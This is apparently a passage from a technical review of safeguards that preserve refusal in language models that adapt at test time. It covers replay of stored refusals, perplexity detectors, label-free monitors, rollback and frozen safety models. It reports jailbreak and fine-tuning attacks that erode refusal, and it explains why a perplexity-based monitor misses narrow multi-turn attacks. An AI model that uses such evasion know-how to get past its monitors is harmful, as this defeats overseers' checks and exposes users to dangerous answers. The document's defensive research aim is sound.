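Training on such combined prompts without the filter raised Llama 3 8B's ASR on JailbreakV-28k from about 1% to 45%, and the model then solved only 3.3% of the mathematics problems. The filter checks the answer's format, which an attacker can easily supply. It is useful for keeping ordinary open-ended requests out of the vote, but it needs a content screen before it.

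### Limiting how far the weights move

The main safety studies don't show whether a KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, protects refusal. Khattar and colleagues switched it off, and the attacks by Feng and colleagues and by Antonelli and colleagues used losses without one. The nearest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained on safety prompts and found that weakening the penalty made the model slightly harder to jailbreak but worse at reasoning. Their reward favoured refusal, and the penalty limited how far the model moved towards it, because a KL penalty resists change in either direction. To preserve refusal, a provider should measure drift from the original weights, whereas Wang and colleagues measure it from the previous step's model.

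Training only a small adapter, rather than all the weights, gives little protection. Antonelli and colleagues trained three models both ways on plainly worded harmful requests. Averaged over the three models and four step counts, ASR@10 was 11% with adapters and 12% with full training, compared with 7% for the frozen models. Full training did much more damage than the adapter in some runs and less in others.

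Limiting the number of steps doesn't help much against an attacker either. After one step on five harmful examples, Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 rose from 0% to 84%, although this attack requires a service that accepts examples from users. The two largest models needed five steps to reach 78% and 94%. A limit of one or two steps might protect some models, but the provider has to test it on its own model.

### Training on refusals at the same time

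Another approach is to include refusal examples in the updates. The best evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning with labels. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, mostly grade-school maths problems. In some runs they replaced part of the maths with harmful requests and answers.

They compared several ways of preserving refusal. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's internal representation of the new training text. Dark Experience Replay (DER) instead stores harmful requests $x$ together with the safe model's output scores $z$, and adds the term

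$$\lambda\,\lVert f_W(x) - z\rVert^2,$$

where $f_W(x)$ are the current model's scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The table shows the ASR for different shares of harmful training data, and the refusal rate for harmless requests when that share was 10%. All figures are in per cent.

| | ASR, no harmful data | ASR, 10% harmful | ASR, 20% harmful | ASR, 30% harmful | Harmless requests refused |
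|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 | 3.0 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 14.4 |

LwF stopped working once a fifth of the data was harmful. KL penalties in TTRL may fail in the same way, because they are also computed on the incoming prompts. DER kept working because it tests the model against stored harmful requests, whatever the new data contain. It needed few of them, since cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

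DER also caused over-refusal. Its stored examples are all refusals, so adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with normal answers, might reduce the problem. The same study tested a penalty on changing important weights, the kind that stabilised EATA on images. With this penalty, the ASR was still 44.8% even without harmful data.

Adding a DER term to label-free updates would be easy, because the frozen model can supply the scores and nobody has to label the users' text. How well it would work is uncertain, because Alssum and colleagues used supervised training over three passes through the data. Their model also seems to have lost its refusals unusually easily, since fine-tuning on mathematics alone did far less damage to most of the chat models that Cao and colleagues tested.

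Wang and colleagues' cache of unanimous answers resembles DER, but they tested its effect on accuracy, not refusal. The cache could preserve harmful answers as well as mistaken ones, so a provider should fill such a cache with answers from the frozen model.

### Why the perplexity detector failed

After an update, the provider can check whether harmful answers have become easier for the model to predict. Antonelli and colleagues built a detector for this from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful reference answer. For pair $i$, let $D_i$ be the answer's perplexity under the original weights minus its perplexity under the adapted ones. The detector computes

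$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{sd}(D)}$$

and flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold set separately for each model (0.77 for Qwen3 8B). Dividing by the standard deviation means that a large, uneven drop can score lower than a small, consistent one.

In their test on four models, the detector caught every update on harmful examples and flagged at most 2% of updates on harmless ones. Each model had only 50 harmless updates, so 2% is one false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The test covered only updates of five steps on five examples.

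Feng and colleagues then applied the detector to 100 attack sessions on Qwen3 8B. It flagged none of them, including the 73 in which the model fulfilled the final request. Recalibrating the threshold to 0.736 didn't help.

The formula shows why. Suppose that an update lowers the perplexity of a share $s$ of the reference answers by the same amount $a$ and leaves the others unchanged. The mean drop is $sa$ and the standard deviation is $a\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, so

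$$d = \sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}.$$

The size of the drop cancels out of $d$, which is 0.23 whenever the update affects five of the 100 answers. For $d$ to exceed 0.77, the update would have to affect at least 38. Training on five harmful examples teaches the model to begin by agreeing, which makes harmful answers on many subjects more predictable. The attack conversations instead mainly weaken refusal on their own subject, as Feng and colleagues point out, so most of the reference set gives no consistent signal.

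Another option is to score each update separately and take the highest score in the session. With the original threshold, this flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of harmless conversations. The best recalibrated version caught 6 of 50 attacks and flagged 5 of 200 harmless conversations. Computing $d$ separately for each subject in the reference answers might detect narrower changes, but it would also create more chances for false alarms.

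### Monitoring without labels for the stream

Image researchers have built monitors that estimate an adapting model's error rate from unlabelled inputs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's uncertainty $u$, which is one minus the probability of its top class. A picture counts as uncertain if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. For the error rate, their lower bound after $t$ batches is

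$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P(u_k > \lambda_k) - P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0 \text{ and correct}),$$

where $P_0$ refers to the original model on the original kind of data. If 45% of the incoming pictures are uncertain, and 10% of the original pictures were uncertain but correctly classified, at least 35% of the new answers should be wrong. This assumes that uncertain but correct answers have not become much more common.

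The monitor allows for sampling error and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance, which was 5 points in most tests. The chance of any false alarm over the whole stream is at most 20%, no matter how often the provider checks. On heavily corrupted pictures, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it raised none on uncorrupted pictures.

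The monitor also detected a deliberately induced collapse, even though a collapsed model is very confident. This is probably because the software resets $\lambda$ after each update, using 1,000 labelled images from the original data. When the model gets almost all of those wrong, the best threshold for finding errors marks nearly everything as uncertain. The monitor therefore needs labels for the original data, though not for the incoming stream. Alarms can also come too late when a short period of bad answers does serious harm.

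This uncertainty signal is a poor measure of refusal, because a model can be confident while explaining how to make a weapon. But a provider can measure refusal directly with a fixed set of harmful requests, because it already knows the right response to each. Repeated checks still make a false alarm more likely. If a provider runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

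### Resets and rollback

Resets limit how long damage lasts. Antonelli and colleagues restored the original weights after every answer, and their attacks still worked because the model produced the harmful answer before the reset. Feng and colleagues' attack fits within one session, so a reset at its end also comes too late. For a shared adapter, scheduled resets should limit slow drift, as they did in image classifiers, but these safety studies did not compare schedules.

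Rollback restores earlier weights when a test fails. Deleting the adapter does this but leaves the conversation unchanged. Feng and colleagues showed why that matters in one experiment on Qwen3 8B. They combined the original or adapted weights with the transcript from either the frozen or the adapting session, then sent the final harmful request.

| Weights | Transcript | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
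| Original | Frozen session | 59% | 67% |
| Adapted | Adapting session | 73% | 85% |
| Original | Adapting session | 60% | 80% |

Restoring the original weights removed nearly all of the rise in ASR@1 but less than a third of the rise in ASR@10. The adapted model's earlier replies, still in the conversation, presumably made the restored model more likely to comply. A provider that rolls back the weights should therefore also restart the conversation, or at least remove the replies written since the last safe version.

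A general refusal test can also miss damage that is mostly confined to one subject. In a test of 200 requests on other subjects, the spillover from these attacks would raise the number fulfilled from about two to about four, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

### Keeping a frozen safety model around the adapting one

A separate safety model with frozen weights keeps working however much the main model changes. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that examines each request first, then either blocks it or adds a short risk report before it for the main model to read. A quick version makes a single pass through the request, while a slower one runs an agent that gathers evidence from long or disguised prompts. Both versions reduced successful jailbreaks, but the tests kept the main model's weights fixed.

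For an adapting model, blocking is more dependable than the risk report, because the report works only if the main model still responds to it, and an update could weaken that response too. The provider should also leave the report out of the training text, or input-perplexity learning will train the model on the report's warnings.

A frozen model can also check the answers, but it will miss some harmful ones. Suppose the adapted model fulfils a harmful request half the time and the checker catches 90% of the harmful replies. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%, so the provider also needs to limit repeated attempts.

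Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the prompt instead. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method changes these numbers slightly to make the reply less harmful, according to OpenAI's moderation service. If $X$ holds the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ is the harm score of the reply, the software adds random noise $U_i$ several times and estimates the gradient as

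$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. It then moves $X$ a small step against $g$ and tries again. On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, the number of flagged replies fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B. The adjustment took between 12 and 28 seconds per prompt on average, depending on the model.

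The same moderation service guided the method and graded the results, so a different judge might still find harmful replies. More importantly, Saglam and Kalogerias tested models with fixed weights, and they note that the method strengthens existing safety training rather than replacing it. A model whose refusals have eroded during adaptation may therefore benefit least.

### Comparing the safeguards

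| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Training on harmful text | Caught 100 of 100 attack sessions | No false-alarm rate; harmless-looking text can pass |
| Numeric-only reward | Votes on open-ended or harmful requests | Worked on one simple mixed stream | Failed on prompts that add a mathematics problem |
| KL penalty | Gradual drift | Helped preserve reasoning | Little evidence on refusal; may miss requests outside the stream |
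| Small adapter, few steps | Large updates | Mixed results on refusal | One step can be enough for an attack |
| Cache of agreed answers | Forgetting earlier answers | Small gain in accuracy | Can preserve harmful answers |
| Stored refusals (DER) | Loss of refusal | Strong results in supervised fine-tuning | Over-refusal; uncertain under label-free rules |
| Perplexity detector | Broad shift towards harmful answers | Caught all five-example attacks | Missed all 100 persistent attack sessions |
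| Label-free risk monitor | Rising error rate, collapse | Worked on image classifiers | Does not measure refusal |
| Resets | Damage that lasts or accumulates | Worked on long image streams | Attacks can succeed before the reset |
| Refusal test with rollback | Broad loss of refusal | Restoring weights removed part of the damage | Misses narrow damage; the transcript remains |
| Frozen safety model | Harmful requests and replies | Reduced jailbreaks of fixed models | Misses some cases, especially over many attempts |
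| Embedding adjustment | Harmful replies | Removed most flagged replies from fixed models | Slow; depends on existing safety training |

For most providers, the best starting point is to screen inputs before every update and check answers with a frozen safety model. Providers with a shared, persistent adapter should also add stored refusals and a rollback rule. The perplexity detector is worth running only where users can supply training examples, the setting in which it worked.

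### A worked rollback rule

Suppose a provider keeps one shared adapter and tests a fixed copy of it after every 500 updates. The test uses 400 harmful requests, and the adapted and original models each answer every request ten times. Three hundred of the requests stay the same from test to test, and the other 100 are recent ones that the input screen blocked. Including recent requests helps to catch narrow damage, because a 20-point rise in the rate of harmful answers on those 100 alone would raise the overall rate by 5 points.

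With $b$ and $c$ again counting the requests that only the adapted and only the original model fulfils, here in ten tries, and $n = 400$, the provider keeps the adapter only if

$$\frac{b-c}{n} + \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} < 0.05.$$

The left side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the rise in ASR@10. These invented results show the rule in use:

| Updates | $b$ | $c$ | Rise in ASR@10 | Upper limit | Decision |
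|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 7 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | Keep |
| 1,000 | 18 | 8 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points | Keep |
| 1,500 | 24 | 9 | 3.8 points | 6.1 points | Roll back |

The measured rise at the third check is below 5 points, but the test can't rule out a true rise above 5 points. Requiring evidence that the adapter is safe makes sense here because rolling it back is easy. In Schirmer and colleagues' setting, an alarm may mean retraining the model, so they put more weight on avoiding false alarms.

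A single check would miss a true rise of 5 points about one time in 20. If refusal has not changed and 16 requests differ by chance, the rule triggers a needless rollback in fewer than one check in 1,000. Each check compares the current version with the original model, because a rule that compared each version with the one before could let refusal decline indefinitely in small steps. Between the second and third checks, for example, the rate rose by only 1.3 points.

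The provider applies the same limit to refusals of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and to wrong answers on 400 ordinary tasks, and counts broken replies separately. If any result exceeds its limit, the software deletes the adapter, restarts open conversations and stops updating until someone has examined the last 500 updates. Refusal could still weaken just after a check and go unnoticed for almost 500 updates, so the frozen safety model must keep running between checks.
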